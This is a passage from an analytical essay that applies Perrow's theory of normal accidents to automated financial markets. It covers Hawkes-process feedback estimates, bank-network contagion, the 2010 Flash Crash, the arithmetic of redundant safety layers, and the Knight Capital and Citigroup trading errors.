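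Min and Borch also consider how a system's surroundings respond to it, which Perrow's tests leave out. In most of his cases the surroundings are natural, such as bad weather at sea or falling rock in a mine. His main exception is the missile-warning system, which watches an enemy who is also watching. He called such surroundings "intentional and self-activating", and Min and Borch apply the phrase to trading firms and their rivals. A program that buys whenever buy orders pile up may do well until other firms notice, and then it may stop working. Some traders also post fleeting quotes to attract orders that the trade-through rule obliges others to send. A quote in an order book may therefore be deliberately misleading, unlike the light at Three Mile Island, which misled people by accident.

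The strongest argument for calling markets complex is that knowledge of them goes out of date, because rivals change what they do once they have learned how a firm behaves. An engineer, by contrast, can keep using what they have learned about how a valve behaves.

### Reaction times

The fastest trading algorithms respond to a change in the order book within microseconds or even nanoseconds, according to Min and Borch. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of trading in a future on the Nasdaq-100 share index at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, often processed successive transactions less than a microsecond apart, but another of the exchange's computers announced them in data packets sent at most once every 7.5 microseconds. A trading firm's software could update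 its own copy of the order book in about one microsecond. The delay in announcing transactions grew about tenfold during bursts of activity, so traders' information was most out of date when trading was busiest.

Links between markets are slower because of distance. The CME's computers are in Aurora, near Chicago, while the shares underlying its index futures trade in New Jersey. A change in futures prices tends to set off changes in share prices, and firms send the signals by microwave and optical fibre. The two sites are roughly 1,200 kilometres apart, and light covers that distance in about 4 milliseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light coming on, which is enough time for about sixty such trips. By comparison, the operators at Three Mile Island had two or three minutes before their steam generators boiled dry.

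Perrow's test for tight coupling is whether a process can wait, which is not quite the same as how fast it runs. In one respect, a market can wait better than a reactor. A reactor core gives off heat after the operators shut it down, but shares remain with their owners when an exchange halts trading. People with debts to meet cannot wait, such as a fund that must answer a margin call by the next day. Leverage therefore couples markets over hours and days, while trading machinery couples them over milliseconds.

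### Where slack remains

By Perrow's other tests of coupling, which concern alternative methods, supplies and substitutes, markets have more slack than Min and Borch's account suggests. When the NYSE stopped trading for three and a half hours on 8 July 2015, Kumiega and colleagues report, traders sent their orders to other exchanges and the market carried on with few problems. Having many trading venues therefore loosens the coupling, although it also adds to complexity. Kumiega and colleagues conclude that, from an engineering point of view, the risk of a breakdown in market machinery "has never been lower", but one outage is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The other exchanges could help because the fault was in the NYSE's equipment. If the trouble had been a flood of sell orders, rerouting them would have spread it to the other exchanges.

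Exchanges can also undo some mistakes, as Perrow's university dean could withdraw a bad decision. American exchanges may cancel trades at prices that are plainly wrong. Cancelling a trade restores the accounts of its two parties, but it does not reverse a sale that a third firm made because it saw the false price.

There is also a delay between a trade and its settlement, when the shares and the money change hands. Since May 2024 most American share trades have settled after one business day instead of two, and the European Union, Britain and Switzerland have set October 2027 for the same change. Shorter settlement gives staff less time to find and correct an error before money moves, but it also leaves fewer trades outstanding, which limits the losses that could spread if a firm fails before paying.

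The nightly close gives people hours to look for cash, check their positions and talk to creditors, but this slack is shrinking. The SEC has approved trading for 22 hours a day, five days a week, on one exchange, NYSE Arca, and for 23 hours on another, 24X. These hours can begin once the processors of the official feed can run at those times. Some private systems already trade overnight. Losing some of the slack may do less harm than it seems, because orders also pile up while the market is closed. The crash of 1987 came on a Monday, after portfolio insurers had ended the previous week with a backlog of sales. Night trading could work off such a backlog gradually, though few buyers would be awake.

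Capital is slack in Perrow's sense of spare supplies, because a bank with more than it needs can take a loss without selling assets. Brunnermeier and Landau report that the United States has softened its supplementary leverage ratio, the kind of simple rule Bookstaber praised, and weakened its version of the international capital rules. The European Union was debating a similar loosening in July 2026. Brunnermeier and Landau explain the trend by the fact that a buffer costs money every day but helps only in a crisis, which the buffer may itself prevent.

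The supply of standing offers to buy is less dependable. Exchanges give some trading firms, called market makers, privileges in return for keeping offers in the book. Under the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement in 2021, market makers in derivatives had to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had a similar rule and excused market makers altogether in extreme volatility. The buffer these offers provide can vanish in microseconds, just when sellers need it.

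Automated markets are thus tightly coupled within the trading day and more loosely coupled from one day to the next. Perrow's chart gives each system only one position, so Min and Borch's placement of automated markets fits the first few minutes of a disturbance better than the following week.

### Measuring feedback

If judgement gives an unclear answer, a measurement might do better. The Hawkes model, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, puts a number on feedback. In a market the events are usually changes in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Some events come from outside, at a background rate μ. Each event also makes further events more likely for a while, by an amount φ that depends on the time since it happened. The expected rate of events at time t is

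λ(t) = μ + the sum of φ(t − s) over all earlier event times s

The branching ratio n is the area under φ, which equals the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. With n at 0.5, a hundred outside events trigger 50 more, which trigger 25, and so on. Counting the original, one outside event leads on average to

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

events in all. That is 2 events when n is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Of these, n/(1 − n) are triggered events, so n is also the share of activity that the market generates itself. At n = 1 the sum has no finite value, and above 1 a single event can start a chain that never dies out. The leverage loop obeys the same arithmetic, with the sizes of successive price falls in place of numbers of events.

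In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied the model to the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index, using 24 million changes in its mid-price between 1998 and 2010. Their estimates of n, made separately for windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, were about 0.3 until mid-2000, climbed to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. These estimates imply that the average outside event led to 1.4 price changes in the late 1990s and to between three and five a decade later. Filimonov and Sornette linked the increase to the growth of high-speed trading.

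To check that high values of n did not just reflect busier markets, they kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their timing, and the high values disappeared. They also compared two days in 2010 with similar falls in price. On 27 April, after a downgrade of Greek debt, n hardly changed, whereas in the Flash Crash of 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95.

Filimonov and Sornette compared the approach to n = 1 with criticality in a nuclear reactor, where each fission sets off, on average, exactly one more. A power reactor is critical in normal operation, so the comparison does not in itself imply danger. A reactor becomes dangerous when it goes above that point without control.

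### The dispute over the estimates

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found that n stayed close to 1 throughout, with no rise. The two studies differed mainly in how long they allowed an event's influence to last. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that it fades exponentially and had looked at half an hour at most. Hardiman and colleagues used a power law, under which a price change still has a slight influence days later, and fitted it to two months of trading at a time.

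They then tried to show where the rise had come from by generating artificial data in which n was always exactly 1 but reactions grew faster over the years, as they had in the real market. When they analysed these data by Filimonov and Sornette's method, n appeared to climb steadily. The method missed many reactions in 1998 because they arrived after the half-hour window had closed, but by 2010 more of them fell inside it.

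If Hardiman and colleagues are right, automation tightened the market's coupling, in Perrow's terms, by compressing feedback into less time, while the share of activity that the market generated itself stayed the same. The shortest reaction time in their estimates fell roughly exponentially, at close to the rate at which computers got faster.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the value of 1 was an artefact. When a model has a long memory, a change in outside conditions can appear in the fit as feedback. To show this, they generated artificial data in which the background rate switched between levels but no event triggered any other, so the true n was 0. Fitting the model to these data gave an n close to 1. A few unusually long gaps between events also raised the estimate.

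Each side had found a weakness in the other's method. A short window cuts off slow reactions, as Filimonov and Sornette had acknowledged in 2012, while a long one spans days and weeks in which the flow of news changes. Filimonov and Sornette's exponential model failed a statistical test in over half of one-hour windows. They attributed the failures to changing conditions during the day, but long memory would also produce them. Price changes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

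Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, found a simple way to estimate the branching ratio, n, from the mean and variance of the number of events in a period. If events are independent, the variance equals the mean. Feedback makes events cluster, and over long periods the variance becomes 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. A variance 25 times the mean implies an n of 0.8, and a variance 100 times the mean implies 0.9. In market data this multiple depends on the length of the period chosen, so the estimate of n does too.

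The argument is still open, and Lee has complicated it. The false half-millisecond states in the official American price feed make one price move look like two in quick succession, and the model classifies the second as a reaction to the first. For eight heavily traded shares in 2016–17, Lee found about three times as much feedback within one second in the raw feed as after merging such pairs. This does not undermine the earlier E-mini estimates, since that contract trades on a single exchange. Lee recommends reporting the feedback within a fixed time, such as one or ten seconds, because the total depends too much on assumptions about the background rate. The fixed-time figure is also more useful for questions about coupling, because it shows how much feedback occurs before a person can act.

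High values of n also occur in markets with no obvious problem. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) puts n for Bitcoin's mid-price at 0.75. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of orders for electricity traded within the day are reactions to earlier orders. The paper attributes this to ordinary behaviour, such as traders splitting large orders into small ones, competing for a place in the queue and revising their quotes. Under stress, the share rose in January and October, did not change measurably in July and may have fallen in April.

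The usual calculation also ignores the size and direction of price changes. A price that moves up and down by a cent a thousand times can have the same branching ratio as one that falls a thousand times in a row. A high branching ratio is therefore poor evidence that a crash is near. It shows that earlier price changes trigger most of the later ones, which is also true on quiet days.

### Dense links

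The branching ratio treats the market as a single stream of events and does not show who is connected to whom. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) studied those connections in a mathematical model of banks that lend to one another. Each bank also owes money to outsiders, such as depositors, whom it must pay first. A bank that earns too little has to sell its investments early at a loss. If that does not raise enough, it defaults, and its lenders may then default too.

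A simplified example shows the main result. Suppose ten banks each owe 100 to other banks and have 5 in spare cash, and one of them fails. In a ring, each bank owes everything to its neighbour. In a complete network, each spreads its debt evenly over the other nine. In the third arrangement, two separate groups of five banks lend only among themselves. The table gives the number of other banks that fail:

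| Loss to the failed bank's lenders | Ring | Complete network | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

With a loss of 27, each lender in the complete network loses 3 and can pay it out of spare cash. In the ring, a single lender loses all 27, fails, and passes on 22. With a loss of 90, each lender in the complete network loses 10, twice its spare cash, and every bank fails. The separate groups do badly after the small loss, because only four banks share it, but half the system survives the large loss untouched.

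Dense links thus absorb shocks until the system's spare cash runs out, and then they spread them. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) notes that the best network therefore depends on how large the shocks are likely to be. Every bank should lend to every other if shocks are mostly small, but if large ones are likely, it would be safest for banks not to lend to one another at all.

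We can't tell from a densely linked system's record of absorbing small shocks how it would handle one ten times the size, though each small shock it absorbs looks like evidence of strength. The model concerns unpaid debts, so it applies to trading only by analogy. Traders who buy a share where its price is low and sell it where its price is higher spread a large sale over many order books, which reduces its effect on prices until the sale is too big for all the books together. The switch from absorbing shocks to spreading them also depends on thresholds. In models of industrial supply where each firm passes on a disturbance in proportion, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the density of links did not affect the risk of a large downturn. Margin calls and automatic selling rules create such thresholds in markets, but nobody outside the firms knows where most of them lie.

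### Comprehension

Complexity in Perrow's sense also depends on whether the people involved can see and understand what is happening. Neither the branching ratio nor a map of who lends to whom measures this. In the electricity market, 95 per cent of orders can be reactions to other orders without confusing anyone. A Hawkes model fitted to the alarms at Three Mile Island might well have given a high branching ratio, but it would not have shown that the operators believed an open valve was shut.

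A direct measurement of complexity would compare what traders thought was happening during a disturbance with what investigators later established. Nobody collects such data routinely. The time it takes to explain a disturbance is a crude substitute. American regulators took almost five months to publish their main account of the Flash Crash, even with access to records that no trader had that afternoon. In October 2014 the price of US Treasury notes soared for six minutes and fell back in the next six, and Min and Borch still say this happened for no apparent reason.

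## Was the Flash Crash of 2010 a normal accident?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close. Much of the loss came within five minutes, with no news to explain it, and most share prices had largely recovered by 3 p.m. in New York. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint findings on 30 September. Their report, the second of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, is still the standard reconstruction.

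### The order to sell 75,000 futures

Worries about Greece's debts had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was already down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy E-minis, the futures on the S&P 500 index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. Only two sales as large had been made in the E-mini market in the previous twelve months. Waddell & Reed had made one of them, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell because the firm combined several algorithms with manual trading and took account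 of price and time. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes.

Tying a large seller's sales to trading volume is a precaution of sorts, since it slows the seller when few people are trading. It works as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers who want to keep what they buy.

The first buyers included longer-term investors and high-frequency trading firms, whose programs usually hold a position for seconds or minutes. They also included arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis in Chicago and sold the same value of shares in New York. Many arbitrageurs sold SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange) that follows the same index as the E-mini. This arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares.

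The high-frequency traders soon held about 3,300 more contracts than they had started with, a large position for firms that usually hold very little. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In the same few minutes they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume, and the algorithm responded to the rising volume by selling faster. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in one minute, a 9 per cent rule sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the rule sells 9,000, even though no more buyers want to keep them.

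The E-mini's price fell by about 3 per cent in the four minutes to 2:45. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds. Standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, enough for some 1,100 contracts, while Waddell & Reed still had about 40,000 to sell.

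At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when filling the orders triggered by a price fall would move the price by more than a set amount. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price steadied when trading resumed and then rose. Waddell & Reed's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It sold more than half of its contracts in the six minutes after the low, at a faster rate than before, while the price was rising. The order therefore cannot have sunk the market without the shortage of buyers.

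### What the safeguards did in the share market

A separate crisis in shares began at about 2:45, when trading firms' safety layers operated as designed. It outlasted the crisis in futures.

Many firms program their trading systems to stop when prices move too far or when their losses or holdings reach a limit, so that staff can check what is happening. On 6 May many of these systems stopped within minutes of one another. Some firms resumed with offers much further from the last price, some traded by hand, and some stayed out. The dealers who normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead, just as the exchanges' order books were emptying.

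A second kind of pause protects a firm against bad data. Trading programs compare prices from different sources and stop if the sources disagree or the numbers look implausible. That afternoon the NYSE was slow to send its prices to the public feed. The delay was about 0.008 seconds on its direct feeds but more than 20 seconds for some stocks on the public feed. A program that compared the two would have received a current price from one and a price from before the worst of the fall from the other. There was both a data fault and a crash that afternoon, and the program had no good way to distinguish them.

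Min and Borch treat the data failure as central to the crash. The regulators considered it secondary, and the sequence of events supports the regulators. Prices fell first in Chicago's E-mini market, which does not depend on the NYSE's data, and many firms told the regulators that they had stopped trading because of the price falls themselves. The late data gave nervous firms one more reason to stay out of the market.

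The NYSE also had its own brake, which briefly suspended automatic trading in a share that moved too far too quickly so that people on the floor could look for buyers. Other exchanges had no such brake and were allowed to bypass an NYSE offer that nobody could trade with immediately, so orders went around the NYSE to exchanges with fewer buyers. According to Min and Borch, many went to Nasdaq, whose systems struggled with the surge. Rerouting spread the selling in 2010, although it kept the market working during the NYSE's outage in 2015.

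Stop-loss orders did further damage. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level, usually at whatever price is then available. This limits the investor's loss as long as someone is offering to buy at close to the chosen level. Once the ordinary offers had gone, many order books held only stub quotes, which are offers to buy at a cent or to sell at close to $100,000. Market makers posted these to meet their duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept them.

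Suppose a share has been trading at $40 and the only offers to buy left are for 200 shares at $39.50, 300 at $38, 100 at $35 and a large number at one cent. Someone sells 200 shares at $39.50. That price sets off one investor's stop-loss order for 300 shares, which sell at $38. The new price sets off another investor's stop-loss order, also for 300 shares. The first 100 sell at $35 and the other 200 at one cent. Neither investor did anything unusual, and neither could have seen the other's order.

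Something similar happened in hundreds of securities. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. A share of Apple traded at almost $100,000. Such prices were rare, though. About 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold for within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

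That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices 60 per cent or more away from those of 2:40. This spared the people who had sold for a cent. But firms knew during the crash that trades might be cancelled, and didn't know which ones. A firm that bought a share at a collapsed price and sold something else to offset the risk could find the next morning that only the sale still stood. Some firms told the regulators that this prospect had made them less willing to buy. The market-wide circuit breakers that the exchanges had adopted after 1987 were not triggered, because they required a fall of at least 10 per cent. Regulators introduced breakers for individual shares only after the crash.

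The safeguards had a mixed record. Min and Borch conclude that they made the disruption worse. That is fair for the firms' simultaneous pauses and the stop-loss orders, but not for the Chicago halt, after which, as they acknowledge, both markets rebounded. No one knows how many firms would have failed without their loss limits, and a trading firm's bankruptcy could have prolonged the disruption well beyond that afternoon.

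### Rival explanations

The regulators blamed a thin market and a large order that Waddell & Reed carried out badly. The firm disagreed, saying in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its sales were about 1 per cent of the day's volume, an amount the market normally absorbed easily. That is probably true of a normal day. But the algorithm also relied on total volume, which was misleading because it counts contracts that fast traders hold for two seconds along with those that investors hold for months.

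The best evidence on the fast traders comes from records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses these records to compare 6 May with the three trading days before it. It classes 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active that day as high-frequency traders, and finds that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but did make the price swings worse. Both findings can be true, because the same trading pattern can be harmless in one market and harmful in another. A fast trader who wants to sell a few thousand contracts on an ordinary day soon finds a longer-term buyer, but on 6 May the buyer was usually another fast trader who was also trying to sell.

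These records cover only the E-mini, so they cannot show what happened between Chicago and New York. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, argue that arbitrage between the two markets broke down. Without arbitrageurs, a large seller can trade only with local buyers, as Menkveld (2017) explains. Menkveld and Yueshen used data from Waddell & Reed and snapshots of the order book every 25 milliseconds. They estimate that the breakdown began at about 2:44:27, a minute before the Chicago halt, and ended at about 2:53:30. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, they also found that the individual shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash.

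They call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The steep fall began at about 2:41, so the breakdown cannot have started it, but may explain why the last minute was so much worse. Firms that withdrew from a share out of fear would also have produced both the gaps between exchanges and the collapse in price, without one causing the other.

Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that limits on arbitrageurs' holdings may have caused the breakdown. As prices fell, arbitrageurs kept buying E-minis and selling SPY. They can soon reverse such trades in a market that moves up and down, but this one moved in a single direction, so their holdings grew. The firms that guarantee their trades limit how much they may hold. After 2:46:30, with prices already rising, SPY traded for about three minutes at a premium to the E-mini that reached five index points or more, roughly half a per cent. To profit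 from that gap, traders had to buy more E-minis and sell more SPY, which those at their limits could not do. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, these limits were another safety layer, and they kept prices in the two markets apart after the recovery had begun.

Millisecond data from Aldrich and colleagues also make the success of the Chicago halt less clear. Until the halt, offers for SPY on Nasdaq reacted to price changes in Chicago within seven or eight milliseconds, about as fast as the cables allowed. For the next eight minutes, the researchers could find no reaction. They also point to a fault in the reporting of off-exchange SPY trades, which had been reaching the public feed later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The outdated prices may have frightened buyers away until the labels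 appeared, or they may have been a by-product of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

The halt is still the likelier explanation for the E-mini's reversal, because the price stopped falling at that moment and in that market. But the timing doesn't prove that the halt helped, since a safeguard that acts only when prices are plunging will always act near the bottom of a crash that reverses quickly.

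The last explanation is manipulation. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, at the request of the United States. The Justice Department and the CFTC accused him of spoofing the E-mini market, or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could fill them. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, reports that Sarao allegedly made $40 million. His program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices a little above the market, 2,400 in all, so that sellers appeared to outnumber buyers. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016.

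Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing does not show that his spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues took 34 days from 2010 and 2011 and measured how the E-mini's price moved in the five seconds after sell orders had built up at those distances. They estimate that 2,400 extra contracts lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). In the crash, the price fell about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much. Similar numbers of distant sell orders had built up on several days in late April and early May without a crash. According to prosecutors, Sarao had cancelled his orders at 2:40, just before the steep fall.

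An estimate from 34 mostly calm days could miss an effect that appears only when a market is close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule out that some algorithms were reading the distant part of the order book and withdrew because of what they found there. But this explanation requires an extra mechanism that has no direct evidence, whereas the sell order and the shortage of buyers are on record.

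They also built a simulation with two fast traders who follow similar strategies and a third trader who stands for everyone else. It produces flash crashes when the third trader withdraws, even without news or a manipulator. This shows only that the regulators' explanation could work. A comparison with 9 August 2011 is more informative. The Chicago exchange received more order messages that day than on any previous day, and investors were just as anxious as during the Flash Crash. Between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. the E-mini followed a similar path but did not suddenly plunge, so fear and heavy message traffic were evidently not enough to cause a flash crash.

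### The crash and Perrow's definition

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said the day after the report came out that there was "no one culprit". His account in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) sounds like a normal accident, with a skittish market, a shortage of buyers, one big algorithmic sale and arbitrageurs who spread the trouble elsewhere. Rob Daly's reading of the same report sounds like a component failure accident. Daly, a trade press columnist, argues in *The Telltale Trade* that there was no systemic issue, only "an inopportune trade" by someone who did not know how few buyers there were.

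Tight coupling is easy to show in the Flash Crash. The steep fall lasted four and a half minutes, and the only intervention that seems to have worked was automatic. Waddell & Reed's staff had 19 minutes to stop their algorithm, but most of the damage in futures had been done by the time the fall was unmistakable.

Perrow's definition also requires several failures, and the case looks weaker on this point. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck and pumps stopped. On 6 May the parts that plainly malfunctioned were the NYSE's link to the public feed and the reporting of trades made away from the exchanges, and neither is known to have started the crash. The sell algorithm sold 9 per cent of volume, as instructed, the fast traders traded as they did every day, and the trading pauses worked as designed.

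Yet Perrow counted the misleading light at Three Mile Island as a failure, although it worked as designed. Trading volume similarly misled the sell algorithm, which was designed to treat the rate at which contracts changed hands as a sign of how many more the market could absorb. The regulators also concluded that high volume is a poor guide to how easily a market can absorb a sale. If safeguards that work as designed but give the wrong result count as failures, the crash had many, including the stop-loss orders, the stub quotes and the data checks that could not distinguish faulty data from a real crash. Counting only broken parts leaves two minor failures in the crash and reduces the number at Three Mile Island from four to three.

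The interaction could have been foreseen in one half of the crash, the fall in the E-mini. The crash of 1987 had already shown that a rule that sells automatically, at any price, into a market with few buyers will push prices down. Daly makes the same point about the 9 per cent rule in a falling market. The fall in the E-mini, or at least the first 3 per cent of it, was therefore close to a component failure accident, with a badly set algorithm as the component.

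Nobody who sold index futures in Chicago, however, had reason to expect that Accenture shares would trade at a cent a few minutes later. Predicting this would have required knowing that many firms' pauses would coincide, that dealers would send small investors' orders to the exchanges at that moment, that stop-loss orders were waiting at particular prices and that only stub quotes remained below those prices. Somebody knew each of these facts, but nobody could see them all together. Traders at the time first suspected a typing error. The collapse in share prices fits Perrow's description of a normal accident well, and it is what the crash is remembered for. On balance, the evidence favours Chilton's reading, except that the crash began with an ordinary mistake.

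The crash fails Perrow's stricter condition for a normal accident, that everyone must have been trying very hard to play safe. Waddell & Reed had previously sold the same quantity over five hours without causing a crash, but this time it chose a cruder method. Market makers met their duty to quote prices by posting offers they did not intend to trade at, a practice the SEC was able to ban within a few months. More care would probably have prevented this crash, but it would not have removed the linked pauses and limits, which firms had adopted because they were being careful.

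Even if Sarao's manipulation caused the crash, it could still be a normal accident. He would not have intended the crash, since his scheme depended on a working market, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. The trigger would have been a crime, but if orders for 2,400 contracts that he never meant to trade could bring down the price of almost every American share, the market was far more fragile than if it took a real sale of $4.1 billion.

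## How can safety devices and backups cause market accidents?

In the Flash Crash, trading firms' loss limits and data checks worked as designed and still helped to empty the order books. Exchanges, brokers and regulators have since added more safety layers. In several of the best-documented trading accidents after 2010, a safeguard, a backup or an attempted repair set off the accident or made it worse. Like Perrow's cases, these accidents cannot be used to estimate how often safety layers do harm, because regulators rarely investigate days when nothing goes wrong.

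### The arithmetic of redundancy

Adding a safety layer is meant to make it less likely that a bad order gets past every check. Suppose a check misses 1 per cent of the bad orders that reach it. If a second check also misses 1 per cent, and the two fail independently, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of bad orders, or one in 10,000. A third such check reduces this to one in a million.

Checks that share a weakness achieve much less. Two of them may take prices from the same data feed, for example, and both go blind when it stops. Suppose a tenth of each check's failures have a shared cause of this kind. The shared cause then defeats both checks in 0.1 per cent of cases, or 10 in 10,000. Each check also fails for reasons of its own in 0.9 per cent of cases, which adds 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.8 in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000. If p is the chance that one layer fails and β is the share of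 failures with a common cause, the chance that all n layers fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Extra layers shrink only the second term.

A safety layer can also act when nothing is wrong. If twenty independent devices each trip falsely on 1 per cent of days, at least one will do so on about 18 per cent of days (1 − 0.99²⁰).

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause | At least one false trip |
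|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.8 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01 in 10,000 | 10.0 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 20 | practically never | 10.0 in 10,000 | 18% |

A safety device that trips unnecessarily is only a nuisance in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled market the trip can itself be a shock, as firms' trading pauses were in the Flash Crash.

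### A repair that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it built up a huge unwanted portfolio in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

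Knight had written new router code for a trading programme that the NYSE was launching that day. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

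When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. This old function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when the order was filled.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but that code had kept Power Peg from running there, so more orders triggered the old function. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software failure, and it would have helped if the new code had been faulty. The operators who cut back the pumps at Three Mile Island also took a step that suited a different accident.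 In all, 212 customer orders at Knight led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight checked incoming orders, but these 212 orders were correct when they arrived, so the checks let them through. The safeguards that might have helped were not connected to the router. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, which no program enforced. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of mistaken positions, which grew by some $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that automatically stopped the router would have acted almost at once.

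The case is therefore as much an argument for one more layer, a kill switch tied to that limit, as it is against hasty repairs. It does not meet Perrow's strict condition for a normal accident, since a second check of the eighth server would have prevented the accident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test of its disaster recovery plan to produce live quotes on the Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had responded with narrow fixes for that one system.

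### 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces the order through the bank's systems.

The screen should have shown the mistake in a field that normally displayed the basket's value at the previous day's closing price. But the data feed behind that field was down, so the system used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, and the trader saw the figure they were expecting. A warning about the basket's total value also lacked market data, so it displayed "Wave notional cannot be found" instead of the total. This was a common-cause failure, because missing data weakened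 both checks at once.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large banks, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with a single click. A final box gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

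As at Three Mile Island, the number of alarms hid the few that mattered. A basket of the intended size would have averaged about $170,000 per stock, while the warnings about order size began at $50 million. A separate box showing only the correct total would have been more useful than the 711 lines of warnings.

Yet the bank's automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
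|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The controls blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the mistaken value. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the whole day, which left time to notice the error, although nobody had installed it as a safeguard. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

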